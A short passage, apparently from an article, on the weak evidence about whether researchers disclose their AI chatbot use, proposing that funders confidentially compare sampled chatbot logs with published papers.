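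None of this evidence comes from comparing what people disclosed with a reliable record of what they did. Detection software makes mistakes, and people may not answer surveys honestly. A research funder could get better evidence by asking a random sample of grant holders to share their chatbot logs in confidence, and comparing the logs with their published papers. If researchers knew about such checks, more of them would probably disclose their AI use.
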